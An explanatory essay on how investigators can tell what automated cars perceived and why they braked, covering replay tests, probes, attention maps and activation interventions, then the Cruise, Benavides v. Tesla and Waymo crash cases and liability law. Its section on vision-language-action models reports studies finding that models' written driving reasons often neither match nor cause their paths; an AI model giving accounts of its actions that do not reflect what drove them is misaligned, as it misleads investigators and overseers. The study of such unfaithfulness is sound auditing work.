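Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb just as the car ahead of an automated car brakes. An investigator replays the recording 100 times with different random numbers, and the automated car brakes 98 times. With the pedestrian removed, it brakes 95 times. The software may still have detected her, because the braking of the car ahead could have been enough to make it brake.

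The difference is 3 percentage points. If the runs are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{100} + \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. But more replays wouldn't solve the real problem. Even after a million of them, a difference of 3 points wouldn't show that she went undetected, because the car ahead was enough to cause the braking without her.

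The numbers below are for two imaginary cars, each replayed 100 times per row.

| Scene | Car A brakes | Car B brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and car ahead | 98 | 98 |
| Pedestrian removed | 95 | 95 |
| Car ahead removed | 96 | 5 |
| Both removed | 4 | 4 |

The simple test gives the same result for both cars. They differ only when the investigator removes the car ahead and leaves the pedestrian. Car A then brakes for her 96 times, while Car B brakes hardly more often than on an empty road. Either Car B failed to detect her or it detected her and did nothing, and its object list should show which. Removing both the car ahead and the pedestrian checks whether something else was stopping the car. If Car A still braked 90 times, the investigator would have to look for a third cause, such as a red light.

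Car A's results show that the pedestrian was enough to make it brake, but she may not have caused the braking on the day, because the car ahead could have triggered it first. The timing of the brake command can often show which one did. Suppose Car A issues the command at 0.30 seconds when she is in the scene and at 0.90 seconds when only the car ahead is. Her presence then made it brake 0.6 seconds earlier. At 50 km/h, the car travels 8.3 metres in that time, which is nearly all of the 9.3 metres it had to spare in the prompt run. A test that records only whether the car braked would miss this difference.

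The car ahead may itself have braked for the pedestrian. In that case, if she had not been there, it would have driven on, and the machine behind it might have done the same. An investigator can reasonably ask both whether her presence caused the machine to stop and whether the machine's perception of her did, and the two questions can have opposite answers. To answer the first, the investigator has to let the other traffic react to her absence. For the second, the car ahead should keep braking exactly as it did in the recording.

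Real scenes have many more candidates. Removing 50 objects one at a time takes 50 replays, removing every pair takes another 1,225, and trying every combination would take about $10^{15}$. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids many of these replays by starting with an empty road and adding each object on its own. If two objects would each force a stop, the method finds both, and it needs only one run per object plus one for the empty road.

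Adding objects can miss causes too, usually those that work only in combination. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez show a scene in which two slow vehicles block both lanes, forcing the car to slow down. By their removal test, both vehicles are relevant. On an otherwise empty road, though, the vehicle in the next lane would probably change nothing, because the car could stay in its own lane. Removal tends to miss causes when any one of them would have been enough by itself. An investigator with only one crash to explain can run both tests.

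Sometimes a hazard doesn't affect a machine's action because no response is needed yet. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a test of causal reasoning in driving models, calls an object dormant if it has no effect on the car now but could have one within half a second. Its example is a pedestrian standing beside a crossing. Removing her from the recording wouldn't change the car's action, even if the car had tracked her perfectly.

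### Looking inside an end-to-end system

An investigator can also run the replay test on an end-to-end system, because the test needs only the system's inputs and outputs. But if the car drives on whether or not the pedestrian is in the replay, there may be no object list to show whether the network missed her or registered her and carried on. Four other kinds of evidence can partly replace the list.

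Some makers train the network to draw boxes around objects as well as to plan a path. A box around a pedestrian shows that information about the pedestrian was present in the part of the network that draws boxes, but not that the part that plans the path used it.

A probe looks for the same information without requiring the maker to have planned for it. It is a small classifier that researchers train on the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it runs. They label thousands of frames according to whether a pedestrian is in the car's path, then look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

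$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

when there is one, and not otherwise. Here $h$ is the list of activations for a frame. If the probe also works on new frames, the activations contain the information. Applied to the late run frame by frame, a probe could show whether the network had registered the pedestrian at 0.1 seconds or only at 1.1.

Like an auxiliary detection, a probe shows that the network held information about the hazard, but not that the network used it. A probe might also recover the colour of the sky from the activations, even if that never affects the path. A powerful probe can also do the detecting itself, since a large enough classifier could find pedestrians in the raw pixels. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and check that they can't learn random labels equally well. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the information was absent, because the network may store it in a form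 the probe can't read.

Attention maps seem to come closer to showing what a network used. Many networks contain attention layers, which calculate how much of each part of the input to mix into each part of the output. Displayed over a scene, these weights look like a picture of what the car was monitoring, and some researchers have treated them that way. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared PlanT's weights with the results of their removal test. They ranked the objects in each scene by attention, looked for the first steep drop in the ranking, and counted every object above it as flagged. A gentle threshold for the drop finds more of the relevant objects but raises more false alarms than a strict one. The table gives the results for one way of adding up the weights. The middle columns use the gentle threshold, and the last column uses the strict one, where attention had flagged a single object.

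| Road | Found, one relevant object | Found, two relevant objects | Flagged objects that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane each way | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

PlanT's attention usually identifies the relevant object when there is only one, but identifies only about half of them when there are two. In one junction scene, it flagged a car straight ahead that was leaving the junction and missed another that was crossing the self-driving car's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT learned to focus on the vehicle ahead because it was trained on a rule-based driver that sets its speed according to that vehicle.

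The last column probably makes attention look worse than it is. The removal test counts an object as irrelevant if another would have stopped the car anyway, or if its effect falls below the 2 m/s and 1.5-metre limits, so some of the false alarms may be backup or weak causes. But that doesn't explain the missed objects, and an attention map that misses another car crossing the path is poor evidence of why the car braked.

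Interventions on activations are the best of the four for showing use. Using the probe above, with $w$ scaled to length 1, a researcher can replace the activations with

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h + b)\,w$$

which moves the probe's score to exactly zero, the borderline between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". The rest of the network then runs on $h'$. Another way is to copy activations from a replay without the pedestrian into a replay with her. If the car stops braking, the network was using what the researcher took out.

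Such a result needs controls. The direction $w$ may represent "anything solid ahead" rather than pedestrians, and the altered activations may be a combination that never occurs in normal driving. A change of the same size in a random direction shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. If the car still brakes after the change along $w$, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, which is the problem of backup causes again.

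*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) tests ways of finding the road users that a trained planner relies on for bad reasons, by masking the internal vectors that stand for individual road users. Masking the vectors with the most influence on the plan, or those whose influence varied between settings, made the plans more stable, but only by also hiding road users that the car had good reason to react to. An intervention can show that the network used its data about a pedestrian, but not that it used the data properly.

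### What a recorder would have to keep

Regulators have known for some time that end-to-end systems don't fit rules written around object lists. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* lists a European Commission paper of 20 March 2025, "DSSAD: Proposal for End2End ADS Systems", which went to the UN working group on recorders. A summary from nineteen months later includes Japan's request that the group look at end-to-end systems separately, which suggests that the matter was still open.

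Recording the activations themselves would take a lot of storage. If a network passes 1,000 vectors, each of 4,096 two-byte numbers, through 30 layers, it produces about 246 megabytes per frame. Fourteen seconds at ten frames a second would take 34 gigabytes, a hundred times the earlier estimate for the images from eight cameras. But an investigator can recompute the activations from the uncompressed frames, the starting state, the random seed and the exact model. If a rule required makers to keep all four, investigators could run every test described here, including probes invented after the car was built.

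### Machines that give reasons

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a sentence before they output a path, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." This would be convenient for an investigator because the sentence appears to identify the object, the danger and the reason for the action, but it is good evidence of the reason only if the path depends on the sentence.

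Manalu and colleagues tested this in four models. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text while leaving the images unchanged, and had the model produce a path from the edited text. In some runs they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. In others they changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", or inserted a decision from another scene. Because any change of wording can slightly affect a model's output, they also measured the effect of a paraphrase and subtracted it.

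They measured each effect as the average distance, in metres, between corresponding points on the old and new paths. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. ORION's results below come from 799 scenes in the DriveLM dataset, and the other results come from 349 recorded driving events in NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision changed | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
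|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, having some sensible text matters more than its meaning. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning more consistently, but changing the decision in the text still moves the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras does. It has the same design as Alpamayo-R1 plus a further round of reinforcement learning, so training may strengthen the connection between the text and the path.

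A fifth is not negligible, though, because blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and the changed decision still moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. A weak response can also be correct. If the cameras show a pedestrian and somebody inserts the words "the path ahead is clear", a good driving model should ignore the words. The edits therefore don't rule out that a model's own, accurate sentence affects its driving. But they do show that the images can largely determine the path without it, so an investigator can't treat the sentence as the cause.

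Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited sentences matched the paths. For every scene in which the text described the car going left or right, they compared that direction with the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance. Bends in the road may explain some of the mismatches. A car that nudges left around a cyclist on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started, and the comparison would count that as a contradiction.

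AutoVLA's explanations predict its path well, but changing their meaning hardly affects the path. Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. The AutoVLA result shows that an explanation can match the action almost every time without causing it, probably because the same images and driving instructions lead to both. Checking whether explanations match behaviour, the obvious way to audit them, wouldn't show whether they caused it.

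An earlier experiment by Song and colleagues, which Manalu and colleagues describe, suggests the same thing. Song's team trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images and text describing the car's situation. Planning could remain strong without the reasoning or the images but got worse without the text. The team concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of training, not a step towards the plan. But they compared differently trained models, so the experiment can't show what a particular sentence of reasoning did in a particular model.

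Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in real driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting the car's path ($r = -0.1$), but with only 13 models, that result is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, about half the score of the general-purpose model it was built on. Some of that gap may reflect poor formatting, because the researchers counted answers they couldn't parse as wrong.

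They also gave models contradictory reasons in a single scene, and Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change at all. This is compatible with the shifts of about half a metre that Manalu and colleagues found, because those are averages over hundreds of events and can easily include scenes with no change. Manalu and colleagues' test is the better guide because it is larger.

The models' written reasons did better when Manalu and colleagues changed the images instead. They took objects that the models had given as reasons, erased them from the camera frames, and had the models write new text and plan new paths. The test covered 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. No model still treated the erased object as present in its new text. The paths changed less consistently. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With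 the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

A written reason is therefore better evidence of detection than of cause. If a model writes "pedestrian" when a pedestrian is in the images, and no longer writes it when an editor removes her, the written reason is good evidence that the model detected her, much like an auxiliary detection. To find out whether she caused the car to brake, the investigator still has to compare the paths with and without her.

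## How the evidence fares in investigations and courts

A replay requires a recording, which after a crash usually belongs to the company that built or ran the machine. In the three cases below, people argued almost as much about who had the data as about what the machine had perceived.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on for about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later filed two reports on the crash with a California regulator. In one, Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, analysed what the taxi did. In the other, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, reviewed what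 Cruise told the authorities.

The table follows Exponent's timeline.

| Seconds from impact | Event | State of the software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | Tracks her correctly and predicts that she will stay out of the taxi's lane |
| −1.9 | The Nissan is still carrying her | Has begun to lose her class and track at times |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | Tracks her only intermittently |
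| −0.3 | She is lying in front of the taxi | Classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer right | Detects "occupied space" ahead |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h | Registers a collision on the taxi's side |
| 1.83 | After a brief stop, the taxi moves off to pull over | Briefly detects her legs but doesn't classify or track them |
| 5.8 | The taxi is still dragging her | Finds one wheel out of step with the others and orders a stop |
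| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good | Has not tracked her since the impact |

Exponent attributes the taxi's braking to the occupied space, meaning that the software had detected something in the way without identifying it. Anyone who saw only the entries at 0.3 and 0.25 seconds before impact would conclude that the taxi recognised a pedestrian and braked for her.

By then it was too late to avoid touching her, because the taxi had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it faulted the software for one failure of anticipation. The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian already showed a possible collision, but the planner didn't account for one, or for her ending up in the taxi's lane.

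The dragging had different causes. The collision software locates an impact using the tracking data from just before it. The lidars supplying those data detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi. The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but the software's map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the taxi drove on.

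A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The signal claim therefore holds for the entire pull-over, but the object claim holds for a moment at most. The taxi eventually stopped, but because of a wheel fault.

Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied, and the public copy of its analysis has long passages blacked out. Smith (2024), a law scholar, noted that the Quinn Emanuel report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover those at General Motors. Quinn Emanuel also didn't interview the regulators, although much of the dispute was about what the regulators had seen.

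Cruise had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to rely on the video to show what had happened, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging in the meetings with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV says the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Several Cruise employees recalled playing the full video over a connection that kept freezing, which Quinn Emanuel thought more likely. Cruise's data timed the pedestrian's landing to a hundredth of a second, but the company had no reliable record of what it played at the DMV meeting the next morning, and a forensic review couldn't determine which file the DMV had seen.

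The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The written reports led to further penalties. Cruise's one-day report to NHTSA had to describe what happened after the crash, but it left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested, and Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. It also paid $112,500 to settle with the California regulator, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

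Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators, but later in 2024 the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). A tamper-evident log would have made no difference, because the omission was in a summary that people wrote and nobody had altered the recording.

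### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

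The car had saved a "collision snapshot", which included what its cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla straight after the crash, received a confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him a drive and told him the data on it were corrupted. For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the snapshot.

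In 2024 their lawyers recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, which could have started a software update and put the data at risk. Instead, an outside expert known online as greentheonly worked from a forensic copy. Within minutes he found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

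The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 52 metres ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 35 metres ahead. The car's planned path ran straight through the parked SUV. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the snapshot helped the company because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer instead concluded that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

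At 100 km/h a car covers 52 metres in 1.9 seconds. A driver who started to react only then would have had very little time, so Tesla's argument depends on how much earlier McGee could have seen the end of the road, which the detections don't show. The car couldn't have stopped in 52 metres either, because it needed 69 metres with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s². Braking from that point would still have cut the impact speed to about 56 km/h.

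In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded $19.5 million to the dead woman's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. She upheld the verdict in February 2026.

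Tesla has appealed. In a supporting brief, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by steering and accelerating, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists the appeal as pending.

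It is hard to know how much the missing data influenced the jury. Tesla calls the dispute irrelevant to the verdict, while a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a significant effect. If that person is right, Tesla's handling of a record that its lawyer called "amazingly helpful" contributed to its loss.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo published its account within a week. The company said its system detected the child and slowed the car (The Washington Times, 2026). By Waymo's figures, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her (Santa Monica Next, *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School*, 2026).

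The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from March, confirms the 17 mph and the braking. It doesn't give the speed at impact or the moment of detection, and it leaves the probable cause open. Investigators had video from a school surveillance camera as well as from the car, so Waymo was not the only source. Waymo said the girl came from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB describes a queue of five cars at a stop sign. She got out of the last car and ran between it and the SUV in front. A queue outside a school at drop-off time is a fairly predictable place for a child to appear.

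The car's speed before it detected her may matter as much as how quickly it reacted. With the same half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 7.4 metres, so the girl would have been roughly that far away when the car detected her. From 15 mph, the car would have stopped in 6.6 metres, just short of her. The delay and braking are assumptions, but the calculation shows that prompt detection doesn't settle whether the car was going too fast beforehand.

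The limit was 15 mph until about 12 metres before the crash site and 25 mph after that. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. It may have been, but it had recently turned left from a stop sign and could still have been accelerating, in which case it might have left the school zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph afterwards. The car's speed log would show which happened.

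NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a separate investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. If Waymo's log shows that the car detected all of them, that is evidence of good perception, but also that the car had good reason to slow down before the girl appeared.

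### Blacked-out reports and an overridden system

In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s stopped in freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla's filings to NHTSA list driver assistance as verified engaged and the speed as 0 mph. Tesla redacted the narrative, the software version and the operating area from the public copies as confidential business information. A reader can't tell whether the cars braked for a phantom obstacle, stopped because the driver had become unresponsive, or stopped for some other reason. The Dutch regulator that approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in April 2026 also sealed its safety review at the company's request.

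Redaction keeps the details from the public and other crash victims, though NHTSA still gets them. Without the software versions, outsiders cannot check whether two crashed cars were running the same release.

Simple data can also strongly favour the maker. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Tesla that crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, gives the system a different name and notes that NHTSA is also investigating. An ordinary crash recorder stores the accelerator position, so this finding needed no perception data. It does not establish whether the car detected the house and warned the driver. McGee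 was also accelerating, and the jury still assigned a third of the blame to Tesla.

### Does detection clear the maker?

Makers can reasonably argue that a log clears the machine if it shows that the machine detected a hazard as soon as its sensors could and immediately braked as hard as possible. No better reaction was available, so the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps with a child who ran out or a Nissan driver who didn't stop. With driver assistance, makers can also blame the driver, as Tesla did in Miami. It argued that if the car could detect the couple, an attentive driver could have seen them, and that watching the road was his job.

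The same entry can also count against the manufacturer, because it shows that the machine had detected the danger. A person who sees a hazard and does nothing is usually in a worse legal position than one who never saw it. Software doesn't know things as a person does, but a log can show that the machine had the information in time to act, and a claimant can then ask what the designers had programmed it to do with that information. In Tempe, Uber's car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and its software suppressed its response for one of those seconds.

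A better design is also easier to propose when the car detected the hazard. According to the Chamber's brief, one test for a defective product in Florida is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If a car failed to detect a pedestrian, the alternative is a better sensor or network, which may not have existed when the company built the car. If the car did detect the pedestrian, the alternative may be as cheap as a warning chime. The Chamber responds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more phantom braking. This is a good argument against changing the brakes but a weaker one against adding a chime, although drivers do learn to ignore warnings that sound too often.

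| The log shows | The maker can argue | The injured person can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt detection and prompt braking | No reaction could have prevented the crash | The machine was going too fast for the place |
| Early detection, late or no response | A human driver was responsible for acting | The machine had the information and its design wasted it |
| No detection | No system of the time would have detected her | The perception system was defective |
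| Nothing, because the data are missing | There is no evidence of a fault | The maker lost or hid the evidence |

Only the first row favors the maker, and even there the Santa Monica investigation shows what the maker may be asked next. In the second row, the claimant still has to show that an earlier response would have changed the outcome. An engineer could test that by replaying the crash with the alternative rule.

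### Reasons to record, keep and release

The more a maker records, the more evidence both it and its opponents have. Without records, Waymo couldn't have said how hard its car braked, and nobody could have shown that the Texas driver floored the accelerator. But a plaintiff can also use records to show that a car detected a pedestrian 35 metres away. If the law lets makers decide what to record and disclose, their safest policy is to record a lot, keep it private and publish the parts that help them.

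Cruise more or less did this on the first night. An executive called the early footage "exonerating" because it showed the Nissan hitting the woman first. The company showed reporters a clip that stopped just before its own taxi reached her, and didn't correct the story after it had the full video.

If makers publish mostly good news, their silence suggests that a record is bad. Suppose half of all crash records favour the maker, and it releases 90% of those but only 10% of the others. When it says nothing, there is a 90% chance that the record is bad. A maker that blacks out every report avoids this inference because it treats good and bad records alike. It loses some good publicity, but that may be worthwhile for a company that expects many bad records.

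Makers give three main reasons for holding data back, and privacy is the easiest to respect. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that Cruise's chief executive wanted to release only four seconds of video to avoid showing the woman's injuries, and few people would want such footage of themselves online. That is a reason not to publish the video, but it doesn't justify withholding it from the injured person or a regulator, or leaving the dragging out of a written report.

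Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold some data than other data. A description of how the planner weighs risks could help a competitor, but a version number seems unlikely to. A company that disagrees could publish a hash of the software instead, which would at least show whether two crashes involved the same release.

The third reason, that outsiders misread data, deserves more sympathy than it usually gets. The first press stories blamed Cruise's taxi for the whole accident, and a fire department statement didn't mention the Nissan. Most people would have misread the Tempe car's slowing for a right turn. But a partial clip also misleads people, and Cruise's misled them for longer than the early headlines did.

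Penalties can change a company's decision about whether to disclose evidence. Cruise's three payments came to about $2.1 million, and losing its permit surely hurt more. Prosecutors listed the publication of its internal investigation among their reasons for settling, so even late disclosure earned some credit. But technical changes are making data harder to obtain. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. These restrictions protect the data from thieves and forgers, but they also lock out the injured person's expert, who then depends on a legal right to the data.

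### The law in December 2026

**United States.** NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. A 2025 amendment gives them five days to report the most serious ones. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash the same day and filed its formal report on the fifth day. Under the order, companies describe what happened before, during and after the crash, and they can claim confidentiality for the three fields that Tesla blacked out. They don't have to include sensor frames or object lists, so NHTSA has to request those separately.

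In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant data from the other, but what it receives depends on how well the other side searches. When electronic data are permanently lost, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. This intent is difficult to prove when the data were on a company's servers.

Federal courts have no special rule for evidence produced by AI. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such evidence to the same reliability tests as an expert's opinion when nobody calls an expert to explain it. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the rule-making committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for public comment until February 2026. In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now. The chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on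 Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert.

The committee planned a small conference on the draft rule for autumn 2026, and the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

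Draft Rule 707's definition of AI would cover a self-driving car, but whether the rule applied to a log entry might depend on what a lawyer wanted to prove with it. If the entry "pedestrian, 35 metres" is used to prove that a pedestrian was there, it is like expert testimony, and the car's reliability matters. If it is used to prove that the car's software produced that output, it can be good evidence even when the output was wrong. Most claims about what a machine perceived are of the second kind, and mainly need proof that the log is genuine. Under existing Rule 902(14), a qualified person can compare hashes and certify that a copy of the log matches the original. Rule 707 would matter more in a small claim, where someone might hand a judge a printout from an app, than in a large case like Benavides, where both sides will have experts anyway.

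The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) goes much further in helping the injured person. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is gigabytes of point clouds.

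If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The claimant needn't show that the maker meant to hide anything, so a company that was merely "clumsy" with its data, as Tesla's lawyer said Tesla had been, would risk losing that part of the case at once. The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A car that stops in a motorway lane for no visible reason might qualify as malfunctioning. Under the directive's introductory text, a product without a legally required logging function also fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement, which gives the UN recorder rules more force.

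A further presumption helps claimants when the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure. They then have to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Makers can rebut all these presumptions, and a good perception record would be an obvious way to do it. The 1985 directive, which has no such duty to disclose, still applies to cars already on the market.

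The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU's "digital omnibus" package moves the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These dates hardly matter for cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to EU vehicle-approval law and only tells the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. The Act treats aircraft, including many drones, and marine equipment the same way. The 2024 text applied the duties directly to AI safety components in machinery, and so to many robots, but the omnibus negotiations reopened the question of whether they should apply directly.

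Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives. It lets ministers make collecting and sharing data a condition of authorisation, and creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. A company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Most of this has yet to take effect, and the government aims to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

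An earlier British law, from 2018, may do more for the pedestrian. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from the maker. The pedestrian has to show that the car caused the accident, but not what it perceived. The insurer, which can afford an expert, can argue that point with the maker later, so she can be compensated before anyone examines the log.
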